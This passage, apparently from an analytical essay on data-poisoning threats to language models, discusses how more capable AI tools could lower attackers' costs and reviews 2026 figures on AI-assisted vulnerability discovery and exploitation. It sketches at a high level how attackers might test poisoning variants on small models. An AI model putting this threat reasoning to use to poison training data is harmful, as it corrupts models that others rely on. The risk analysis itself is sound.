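That benefit can arrive slowly, as it did after Thompson's lecture. Researchers eventually learned to detect his attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler and using the result to check the original.

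### Attackers with more capable AI tools

The record so far mostly reflects people with limited time and skill. AI tools that can read a paper, write the code and run the experiments would reduce the cost $C$ in the work-averse model and bring more people into the Goldilocks zone. The tools would not by themselves get a page past a developer's filters, but they might reduce the uncertainty by letting an attacker train small models and test many versions of an attack before publishing any.

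The 2026 evidence on AI and attacks is mixed, and it concerns software flaws rather than poisoning. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws found with AI assistance and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the overall ratio of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but Garrity could link only 126 to published CVEs and one to a real attack. He concludes that the effect has been "real but modest".

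These figures mostly track flaws that researchers found and disclosed, so they don't measure what attackers do with AI. They are also preliminary, because evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Neither company shows that AI caused the changes, and both sell products that help customers respond to them.

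Garrity's data also shows how percentages can mislead about risk. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but published flaws rose by 45%, so the exploited share fell. The share of poisoning methods used in attacks could also fall while attacks increase, if AI tools help researchers publish many more methods.

How well the past scarcity of attacks predicts the next few years depends on what held attackers back. If they lacked skill, capable AI agents could turn old papers into working attacks quite suddenly, with little warning in the record of past attacks. If they lacked access to training data, more widely available expertise would change less, at least until attackers found a more reliable way to get that access.
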